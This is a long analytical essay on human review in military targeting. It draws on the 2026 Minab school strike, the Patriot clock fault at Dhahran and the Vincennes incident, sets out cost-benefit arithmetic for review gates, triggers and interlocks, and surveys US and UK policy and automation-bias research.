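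The school building was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base, which American missiles also hit that day. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies military intelligence to American commanders, sent Central Command data that still coded the building as a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used this outdated information to set the coordinates for the strike.

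One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The note never reached a commander. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target and asked what formal procedure an analyst could use to report such a concern.

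Senior officers also received more general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to CNN's sources (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The alerts were part of the software in which staff prepared the targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two sources told CNN commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

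These warnings reportedly concerned the age of the data and did not mention a school. An officer who dismissed one was therefore accepting a risk of unknown size, which is easier than ignoring a specific danger. In protocol terms, the software had a trigger but no review gate, because the process could continue without anyone examining the record.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people normally review lists of preselected targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. That review should have been another chance to catch the error. If something looks odd, reviewers can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images, but his sources did not know whether anyone had done so. Reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to ask, although Reuters later found the school in Iranian business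 listings.

### A database that few people can correct

The official record is kept in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. GAO, the U.S. Congress's auditor, found in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that MIDB relied heavily on manual updates and could not store all the information that forces needed. It was also connected to hundreds of other intelligence and planning systems, so one outdated entry could appear on many screens and look well established.

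Most of those users cannot correct what they see. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) allows only accounts with a "responsible producer" code to create, change or delete the records that the producer controls. Other users with the right permissions can send a data change request. The restriction protects the database from careless edits, but other users who notice an error must rely on the producer, often in a different organisation, to correct it. Unless someone turned the 2019 note into a change request, the producer responsible for Minab may have had nothing to act on.

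The same standards do limit the age of some target material. In ordinary planning, staff must revalidate target graphics (annotated images of a site) every five years. In a crisis, they must revalidate all relevant ones "as quickly as possible" before operations begin. A revalidated graphic keeps its original production date and gains a second date, which helps readers tell old evidence from a recent review, but the second date doesn't show what the reviewer compared the image with. When a command asks another organisation for detailed work on a target, it must also ask for a statement that each facility is "still present" or has been verified. A statement that the building at Minab was "still present" would have been true, because only its use had changed.

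Newer pictures alone might not have solved this. The imagery behind the strike was seven years old, according to the Decoder. An image from 2019 would have shown the fence and the separate entrance, so someone who compared it with an earlier picture or asked what the building was for could probably have found the evidence. To be useful, revalidation has to check what a site is used for as well as whether it still exists.

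DIA began work on MIDB's replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. MARS was meant to take in data automatically, include publicly available information and detect anomalies, all of which could have helped at Minab. But the switch is years behind schedule. GAO warned in 2020 that hundreds of systems would have to connect to MARS, and cited an early estimate of $155 million to modernise just three targeting systems to take full advantage of it. DIA planned no significant upgrades to MIDB in the meantime, so the delay has prolonged reliance on the old system.

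DIA also intended to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records in MARS. That would have made it easier to enter the 2019 correction, but also to enter mistakes, and GAO found it unclear how DIA would check the new records in time. A wrong edit could expose a civilian site to attack, or protect a real threat by marking a missile depot as a school. A safer arrangement would let any analyst put a hold on a target at once, while only the responsible producer could rewrite the record or lift the hold.

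### Why optional vetting matters

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. In validation, a command decides whether attacking the target would be lawful and would serve its objectives. A lawyer can therefore validate a building listed as a naval headquarters, and apply the law correctly, without discovering that the listing is out of date.

American doctrine made vetting optional, according to the Decoder. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether that review included vetting.

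Flexibility makes sense for a mobile missile launcher that may leave within minutes, but much less sense for a building that has been on a target list for years. An optional step is also dangerous because people later in the chain may assume that somebody has already done it.

In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), working from outdated maps, had identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to the New York Times. George Tenet, the agency's director, later told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort", and that it had suffered because his staff were spread too thin. If each target record included the name of the person who vetted it, the date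 and the evidence they used, the next officer could check whether the vetting had happened.

### Software, human error or staff cuts

People disagreed from the start about whether artificial intelligence had caused the strike on the school. The Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen and can suggest and rank targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the system helped identify top-priority targets in Iran and choose weapons for them. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ran inside Maven. The Decoder reports that the two together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

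In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human mistake. Albergotti's sources agreed. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while people had built the list of fixed sites over decades. They added that software might even have prevented the strike, because it can compare images and search public information faster than people can.

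Bloomberg later attributed a larger role to Maven, according to EconoTimes's summary of its investigation. Bloomberg cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. The software had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

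These accounts are largely compatible. The label was wrong long before Maven used it, and the Belgrade bombing shows that an outdated record can cause such a strike without any AI. But a recommendation from Maven could look like a second opinion when it only repeated the old record, much as the crew of the Vincennes heard one stray transponder reply twice. Bloomberg's sources are also anonymous, but they seem better placed than the officials who spoke in March, when the inquiry had barely begun. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not show what the person checked.

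Others blame staff cuts. In 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Hegseth later cut sharply. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on no-strike lists, the registers of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. With a current list, the same building would have appeared as both a target and a protected site, a conflict that a trigger can detect. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, and linked their absence to the cuts.

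The target record had been wrong for years before the cuts, so they could not have caused the original error. Bryant also said that staff knew while he worked there that the no-strike list was out of date. The shortage of people who check targets also predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. DIA had also given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. The cuts probably removed one of the last groups that might have found the mistake.

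### Changes to Maven and an unpublished inquiry

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. Planners use more public information, and Central Command has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

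These changes address the right problem, but Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. A warning in Maven could therefore leave the record uncorrected, as the 2019 note did, unless a person relays it to MIDB and the responsible producer acts on it. The Pentagon has not released figures on how many outdated targets the new checks find or how often they raise false alarms. Too many false alarms would add to the reviewers' workload and get them used to clicking past the warnings.

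The Pentagon's inquiry could answer many of these questions. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Cohen, and in May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relayed news that officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, it was still unpublished and had no release date. Until it is published, the public account of what went wrong depends heavily on anonymous officials.

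Secrecy also does practical harm. DIA analysts almost always review the whole body of intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab, Cohen's sources said. A U.S. official replied that the inquiry was meant to take its place. The same sources said Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while it was still launching strikes on Iran. Planners working from the same database could have used findings about Minab to look for other records with the same fault.

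### A third of a second at Dhahran

At Dhahran in 1991, a fault in the input to a Patriot battery let through the Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. In a 1992 report, the GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer measured time.

The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started up. To get seconds, it multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends, much as one third never ends in decimal, and the computer kept only the first 24 bits. What it dropped made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. In 100 hours there are 100 × 60 × 60 × 10, or 3.6 million, tenths of a second, so the total error was

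3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

When a Patriot's radar first detects an object, the computer predicts where a missile on that path should appear next and searches a small window there, called the range gate. If the window is empty, the computer treats the detection as false. A timing error of 0.34 seconds moves the window by nearly 690 metres, based on the missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second implied by the GAO's figures.

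| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.16 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.25 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 687 |

The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. It searched for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky and found nothing. The system showed the crew no target, so a rule requiring a person to approve each launch would have made no difference.

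The Army had known about the drift for two weeks. Israeli crews reported on 11 February that the window shifted noticeably after eight hours, and the Patriot project office calculated that the system would lose its targets after about 20 hours. Officials assumed other users did not run their batteries for that long. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and taken a minute or two. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

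An earlier software correction may have made the timing error worse. Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, pointed out in 1992 that the computer used the difference between two times, so nearly equal errors in both should mostly have cancelled out. But programmers had added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the places that needed it. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one, leaving almost the whole error in the result.

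### Keeping inputs current

The failures at Minab and Dhahran both suggest that information should expire after a set period. For a target record, the period should run from the last observation of the site, because counting from the last review would let staff renew old evidence indefinitely. For a computer that drifts, it should run from the last restart. A limit of eight hours would have kept the Patriot's window within 55 metres of the right place, but the crew were warned only about "very long" run times, which didn't tell them when to restart.

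Suppose that one military site in 1,000 becomes civilian each year, and that a command has 1,000 targets whose records are all seven years old. About seven of those targets will now be civilian. If records instead expire after five years and their ages are spread evenly up to that limit, the expected number is about 2.5. If analysts verify every site two days before the strike and catch every change up to then, the expected number is about 0.005. Even if they miss one change in ten, it is still below one. Expiry dates help analysts decide which records to check first, but fresh verification removes much more of the risk.

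Checking 1,000 sites at 20 minutes each would also take about 333 hours, or 42 analysts working an eight-hour shift. Deleting every old record would be faster and would spare the seven civilian sites in this example, but it would also remove 993 real targets, some of which might be launching missiles at cities or ships. An expired record should therefore go to a review gate, where analysts can start with the most urgent threats and release each target as they confirm it. They need a source other than the record, such as a new image compared with an old one, a local map or a business directory.

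A correction has to reach every copy of the record. When an analyst reports that a base has become a school, a hold should go to every system that contains the target, including strike lists and coordinates already loaded into missiles. Each recipient should acknowledge the hold, because messages can be lost. If a system does not respond, someone has to contact its operators before the target can return to any list. A software correction is likewise complete only when engineers have installed it everywhere it is needed, including on every affected battery.

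Crews also need to know when their own equipment is unreliable. A warning in a maintenance log is little help to an officer with minutes to decide, as the unreported IFF faults on the cruiser USS Gettysburg later showed. The display should put the fault beside the information it affects, such as by showing the hours since restart next to the radar status, or marking an identity as doubtful when the IFF set has failed its last test. The rules for using that information should change at the same time. If an IFF set cannot receive replies, neither friendly nor enemy aircraft will seem to answer, so the crew should give the lack of a reply no weight.

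## Where mandatory human review belongs

Human review takes time and sometimes blocks a correct decision. Rechecking 1,000 targets before a strike could take 42 analysts a full shift, and a crew with 17 seconds to stop a missile can't check anything in detail. A protocol therefore has to specify which outputs a person must examine. The choice depends mainly on how often the outputs are wrong, how often reviewers notice the errors, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

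### When a gate is worth its cost

Suppose a system recommends firing at a track. If the recommendation is wrong and nobody checks it, the result is a wrongful engagement. A review gate prevents some of these, but it delays every case, and reviewers will sometimes reject a correct recommendation and let a real threat through. The gate is worth having when

p × c × L > D + (1 − p) × f × M

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
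|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the output is wrong | 0.01 or 0.2 |
| c | Catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect | 0.7 |
| L | Loss from a wrongful engagement | 100 |
| D | Cost of the delay | Varies |
| f | Share of correct outputs that reviewers reject | 0.05 |
| M | Loss from a missed engagement | 20 |

The left side is the average harm the gate prevents per case, and the right side is the average harm it causes. The values are illustrative, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

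If one output in 100 is wrong, review prevents 0.01 × 0.7 × 100, or 0.7 units of harm per case. Rejecting correct outputs causes 0.99 × 0.05 × 20, or 0.99 units, even if review takes no time. Reviewing everything would therefore do more harm than good. If a trigger instead selects cases in which one output in five is wrong, review prevents 14 units per case and causes 0.8 plus any harm from the delay. Review is then worthwhile unless the delay causes more than 13.2 units of harm.

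Ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The trigger here sends 30 outputs to review, including six of the ten errors.

| Policy | Wrongful engagements | Correct outputs rejected | Total loss, before delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review everything | 3 | 49.5 | 1,290 |
| Review the 30 selected cases | 5.8 | 1.2 | 604 |

Reviewing everything leaves the fewest wrongful engagements but has the highest total loss. That ranking depends on how large L is relative to M. If L were above about 141 instead of 100, reviewing everything would be better than reviewing nothing, as long as the delay caused little loss. If M were above 350, as it might be if a missed missile could sink a ship, even the gate for selected cases would do more harm than good.

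Delay matters mostly because it causes more missed engagements. Thirty seconds of review does little harm when the crew has five minutes. If review instead makes half of the real threats impossible to stop, D in the selected cases is 0.8 × 0.5 × 20, or 8. The gate still has a net benefit of 5.2, but with M at 100 it would produce a large net loss.

Solving the formula for p gives the lowest error rate at which a gate pays:

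p = (D + f × M) ÷ (c × L + f × M)

With the example's values, this is 1.4 per cent if delay causes no loss, and 8.5 per cent if each delay causes a loss of 5 units. Planners can compare a proposed trigger with that figure by calculating what percentage of the cases the trigger selected in exercises turned out to be wrong.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Some duties to check a target apply whether or not the check would prevent more harm than it causes. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A commander could not defend skipping a feasible check by showing that it would have prevented 0.7 units of harm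 and caused 0.99. Feasibility depends partly on the time available, so the law and the formula will often lead to the same decision. Where they differ, planners can use the formula to add reviews to those the law requires but not to remove any.

Choosing the values of L and M is also a moral judgement, because it weighs the lives of airline passengers against those of a ship's crew. A senior commander should make that judgement in advance and put the reasons in writing, so that a junior officer does not have to make it during an attack.

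The formula also treats each case separately. An outdated database can put several civilian buildings on the same strike list, and a misconfigured IFF set can mislabel every aircraft that evening. Here one good review may prevent many wrongful engagements, so the formula understates the review's value.

The error rate isn't fixed either. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the Maven targeting system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are old and don't directly give p, the share of outputs reaching the gate that are wrong. But they show that a gate may be essential in snow even if it isn't worthwhile in clear weather. The catch rate also varies, and tends to fall when reviewers are busy or rarely see an error.

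### At identification or just before firing

The simplest protocol requires one human review, immediately before firing. It covers every shot, and few tracks get that far, so the workload is small. The reviewer also has all the evidence the crew has collected. On the Vincennes, the captain in effect performed this review, but by the time he decided to fire, the F-14 label was three minutes old and he had little time to go back to the IFF evidence.

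Mandatory human review at identification would have stopped the process at 10:20, before the label spread and while the crew still had time for another check. It can also cover the opposite mistake, a real missile labelled friendly, which would never reach a review placed just before firing.

The drawback is that the crew must review more cases, since many aircraft labelled hostile turn away and nobody shoots at them. If only one hostile label in five would lead to an engagement, the average stakes of each review fall to a fifth. In the example with a 20 per cent error rate, the most harm that delay can do before review stops being worthwhile then falls from 13.2 to 2.64. This lower limit is less of a problem because delay usually does less harm while the aircraft is still far away.

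A protocol can use both gates, but each one leaves fewer errors for the next to catch. With the example's values, the first gate lets through 30 per cent of the wrong outputs and 95 per cent of the correct ones, so the error rate falls from 20 to 7.3 per cent. An equally good, fully independent second gate would prevent another 5.1 units of harm per case but would itself do 0.93 units of harm, plus any from delay. A fourth such gate would do more harm than good even with no delay. In practice, adding gates would stop being worthwhile sooner, because later reviewers usually rely on the same evidence as earlier ones.

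Aircraft should probably get a full review at identification if a trigger has occurred, then a short check before firing. The check should cover only what may have changed, such as whether this is still the same track and whether its height and speed still fit the label. For buildings, analysts should review a target when they add or renew it and again shortly before the strike.

When a missile leaves only 17 seconds to respond, there is no time for either gate, so the review has to take place before the crew turns on automatic fire. The reviewer examines the limits of the prior authorisation instead of a single target, checking whether the permitted zone overlaps an airline route and whether a friendly jet could meet the preset definition of a missile. If either is true, the officer should narrow the limits or keep the system in semi-automatic mode.

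### Choosing the triggers

A good trigger is a condition that a computer or an operator can recognise at once. The thresholds in this table are examples.

| Trigger | Example | Why it needs review |
|---|---|---|
| Changed identity | A track goes from "unknown" to "hostile" | Every later step will use the new label |
| Conflicting sensors | A repeat IFF query gives a different answer | At least one reading is wrong or belongs to another aircraft |
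| Degraded equipment | An IFF set fails its self-test, or a computer has run for eight hours without a restart | Missing or distorted data can look normal on the screen |
| Unexpected place or type | A "fighter" is climbing along an airline route, or a "ballistic missile" is flying level | The object doesn't behave as its label predicts |
| First engagement | The first automatic shot after a deployment, software update or change of rules | A mistake in the settings would affect every later shot |
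| Old record | Nobody has checked a building's use since the last set deadline | The site may have become civilian |

Flight 655 would have met at least three of these conditions before the captain decided to fire. Its identity changed, its IFF readings conflicted, and it was climbing inside an airline corridor.

The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule measures how well a trigger separates wrong outputs from correct ones. The trigger in the 1,000-output example flagged 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and about 2.4 per cent of the correct ones, a ratio of roughly 25. The chance of error was 20 per cent among flagged outputs, compared with 1 per cent among all outputs. A trigger that flagged 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and 30 per cent of the correct ones would have a ratio of two. The chance of error among its flagged outputs would be only 2 per cent, barely above the break-even rate, and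 it would send 303 cases to review instead of 30.

Adding triggers has a similar effect. Five independent triggers that each flag 2.4 per cent of correct outputs will together flag about 11 per cent. Some of these reviews will be worthwhile, but planners should remove a trigger that keeps sending correct outputs to reviewers and rarely catches an error that the others miss.

A trigger also must not depend on the judgement it is meant to check. A rule requiring review when the operator is unsure would not have helped on the Vincennes, because the supervisor who announced the F-14 did not seem unsure. A rule based on the two IFF readings would have applied regardless of his confidence. Crews should still be free to ask for a review that no trigger requires, since nobody can list every unusual situation in advance.

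Among the American bills on military AI, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closest to this approach. According to Just Security, it would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. The bill counts intelligence support for lethal targeting and decision support in time-sensitive operations as "high-consequence" uses of AI. Designers would still have to turn "uncertain" and "anomalous" into thresholds that a machine can test.

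### Making the gate impossible to skip

At Minab, the targeting software reportedly warned that records were old, and staff carried on. An interlock, a mechanism that blocks one step until another condition is met, would have stopped them. A microwave oven has one that keeps it from running with its door open.

In an air defence system, an interlock could put a track on hold when a trigger applies, so that the launch circuit will not accept a fire command for it. The crew could fire only after a reviewer had examined the evidence and entered an approval, which the computer would attach to that track, its current identity and the time. The approval would lapse after a set period, perhaps 60 seconds, or as soon as the identity or track number changed. The last condition matters because track numbers can move from one aircraft to another, as number 4474 did in 1988. Targeting software could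 similarly keep a building's coordinates off the strike list until an analyst had recorded a fresh check.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety, supports this in general terms. It ranks designing a hazard out first, and it ranks engineered safety features such as interlocks above warning devices, and warning devices above procedures and training. The warnings in the targeting software were therefore a fairly weak safeguard by this ranking.

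An interlock can't make a person think about a decision, even though it can force them to act. The captain of the Vincennes turned a firing key that the ship required before it could launch its missiles. A review gate needs an interlock to ensure that the review happens and good on-screen evidence to make the review useful.

Crews also need a way to bypass a failed interlock. Warships already have "battle short" switches, which keep equipment running in combat by overriding its automatic protective cut-outs. An override for a review gate should apply only to specified emergencies, such as an incoming missile, and should automatically record who used it and why. If staff could use it whenever they were in a hurry, they would soon use it routinely.

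### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only "F-14, hostile, recommend engage" has almost nothing to review. Just Security similarly criticizes the American bills, questioning whether people have meaningful control if they approve an AI system's final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it.

The display should show the evidence for the label, with the source and age of each item. It should show evidence against the label just as prominently and mark anything missing or unreliable. It should also show how much time remains and what will happen if the reviewer does nothing.

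For Flight 655 at 10:20, one screen could have held everything important:

- Two IFF checks show only a civilian-type reply (Mode III). One console shows a military reply (Mode II), with its range window still set near the airport.
- The aircraft is at 6,160 feet and climbing.
- It is inside an airline corridor 20 miles wide.
- The ship has detected no fighter radar from it.
- A flight to Dubai is due from the same airport and running late.
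- About two minutes remain before it comes within 20 miles.

The ship's crew or computers had nearly all of this information, but no single person had it all in front of them. A reviewer could have read the list in about 15 seconds. The list shows that the F-14 label depended on a single doubtful reading, though it doesn't prove that the aircraft was an airliner.

Besides approving or rejecting a track, the reviewer should be able to return it to "unknown", ask for a particular check or pass the case to a higher authority. These options make it less likely that wrongly doubting a real threat will lead to a missed engagement, which reduces the harm from false rejections in the formula.

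### The Pentagon's directive and safety standard

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. The 2023 version was still in force in July 2026, when the House bill described below proposed to order an update.

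Some of the directive's requirements resemble parts of a review protocol. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The inability to stay within those limits acts as a trigger for review, and the need for operator input acts as a gate. Operators must also have displays they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

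The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot and Aegis in their usual defensive roles should therefore not need this approval, though the design and testing requirements still apply. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It also does not cover the intelligence databases that supply targets to weapons, so none of the reviews it requires would have stopped the Minab record.

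MIL-STD-882E sorts software functions into five categories according to how much control they have and whether anything else can prevent an accident. The category and the worst likely outcome together determine how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. The illustrative examples in this table do not come from the standard.

| Category | Software's role | Example | Level of scrutiny if an error could kill |
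|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to step in | Unsupervised automatic fire | 1 (highest) |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | Automatic fire that an operator has time to veto | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | Recommended fire with an independent identity check | 2 |
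| 4. Influential | Gives information for decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it | A display of past air traffic | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in controlling hazards | A staff roster | None beyond confirming the category |

At level 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out detailed safety tests. Level 2 drops the analysis of the code, and level 3 also drops the analysis of the design.

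Adding a human reviewer could therefore reduce the engineering work required on the software. That is reasonable if the reviewer has independent evidence and enough time. If the reviewer sees only the software's own label, the system loses some engineering scrutiny and the review adds little protection. No reviewer could have seen the Dhahran timing fault on the screen, because it was in the code. A programme that claims a lower category because a person approves each shot should have to show, in tests, how many errors that person catches.

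### The 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence policy bill with the most detailed rules on human control that Congress had yet considered. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main design requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop its action. The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it, record the data and logic it used to select targets, and have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The draft would also write the directive's existing review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses.

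Just Security describes two of the sections. Section 1647 would require autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes understanding the operational context and being able to stop the weapon. Officials would have to sort systems into two risk tiers, each with its own level of human judgement. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. The draft would also require training in how to question, override or disengage a system, and would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement.

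The record-keeping requirement may be the most useful for this purpose. The Vincennes investigators could not recover what the captain had on his console. A record of the data and logic behind each target would show whether a reviewer had enough evidence to catch a mistake. But the published descriptions of the June draft do not mention a minimum review time, a list of triggers or a point in the engagement chain where review must happen.

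The House bill is less direct. Section 1524 would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The directive would then cover software such as Maven, which it now largely leaves out. The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), a separate proposal by Senator Adam Schiff, also covers semi-autonomous systems that use AI to prioritise or recommend targets.

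Another House proposal would come close to a mandatory independent check. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after the law took effect, except in missile defence. The idea is good, but a non-AI source can also be wrong. At Minab, a commander could have "verified" the target against the outdated database.

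None of these provisions was law in early December. The House passed its bill on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to move towards debating the committee's version failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two bills. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the versions both chambers published that day still differed. Negotiators often change or drop provisions at this stage, so the June draft is evidence of what the committee wanted but may not match the final law.

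### Britain's broader rule

The United Kingdom's main rule is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers more than the American directive because it applies to AI throughout defence, including programs that recommend targets but control no weapon.

The publication puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires clear human responsibility for AI systems and "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout their lives. Major defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for applying the rules, and project teams must assess and record ethical risks. For weapons, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase is about as flexible as the American one, but because the means of control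 must be defined, a reviewer or inspector can ask to see the definition.

### Is "appropriate human judgment" too vague?

Critics say the phrase lacks a clear definition, so very different practices can satisfy it. One commander might require an officer to compare three sources before approving a target, while another might accept a click on a recommendation. Just Security raises two questions that the bills leave open: how much time, information and independence operators need, and whether people who must validate hundreds of recommendations quickly can really exercise judgement.

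Without a minimum review time, it is hard to tell whether a command has enough reviewers. A Pentagon official stated in a sworn declaration, quoted by Just Security, that Maven workflows helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran war. That is one target every 2.9 minutes. Even at that rate, seven people working at any given time could have spent 20 minutes checking each target. The strike rate doesn't show how much review took place, since staff may have examined many targets beforehand. But under a rule with a minimum time, planners would have had to do this calculation and find the staff.

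Vague wording also makes agreement easier. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents accepted the general principle in November. A government could claim that almost any system with an operator meets it.

The U.S. government made a case for flexibility in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that the right level of human judgement varies between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon. The formula supports this, since the same gate can prevent a great deal of harm when an aircraft is five minutes away but cause harm when a missile is 17 seconds away. Even the House proposal with the five-year verification rule exempts missile defence. A detailed law could also become outdated as sensors improve, or encourage crews to satisfy the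 wording without examining the evidence.

The basic definitions are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's terms while keeping their basic structure. That seems sensible for review rules too, because the word "appropriate" is less of a problem than the lack of any requirement to define it for a particular system.

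Congress could keep the general standard and require the Pentagon to set the details before each system enters service. For each use, officials would specify the review gates and triggers, the evidence the reviewer must see, the minimum time for review and the conditions for an override. A Patriot battery could then have one set of rules for aircraft and another for ballistic missiles. The thresholds would have to stay secret, since an enemy who knew them could try to trigger reviews. Inspectors and congressional committees could still compare them with what crews did.

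## Why reviewers approve wrong outputs

The worked example of a review gate assumed a catch rate of 70 per cent. If the rate were 35 per cent and delay made half of the real threats impossible to stop, the gate would prevent 7 units of harm per selected case but cause 8.8. Experiments suggest that a rate this low is quite possible, especially when the machine is usually right.

### Errors with and without an aid

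Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people miss events that a computer fails to report and whether they follow its wrong advice. They gave 80 student volunteers a simple flight simulator (Aviation Today, *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer*, 2000). All the students could see instruments that were always correct, and half also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended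 a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time, so they caught about 35 per cent of the errors.

*Automation*, a report on the same line of research, found that the aid did modestly improve performance on events it handled correctly. If an aid raises correct responses by 2 percentage points when it works and lowers them by 38 when it misses an event, it helps overall as long as it misses fewer than one event in 20 and all events matter equally. Events don't matter equally in air defence, because one missed error can destroy an airliner.

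### Reliable machines and rare mistakes

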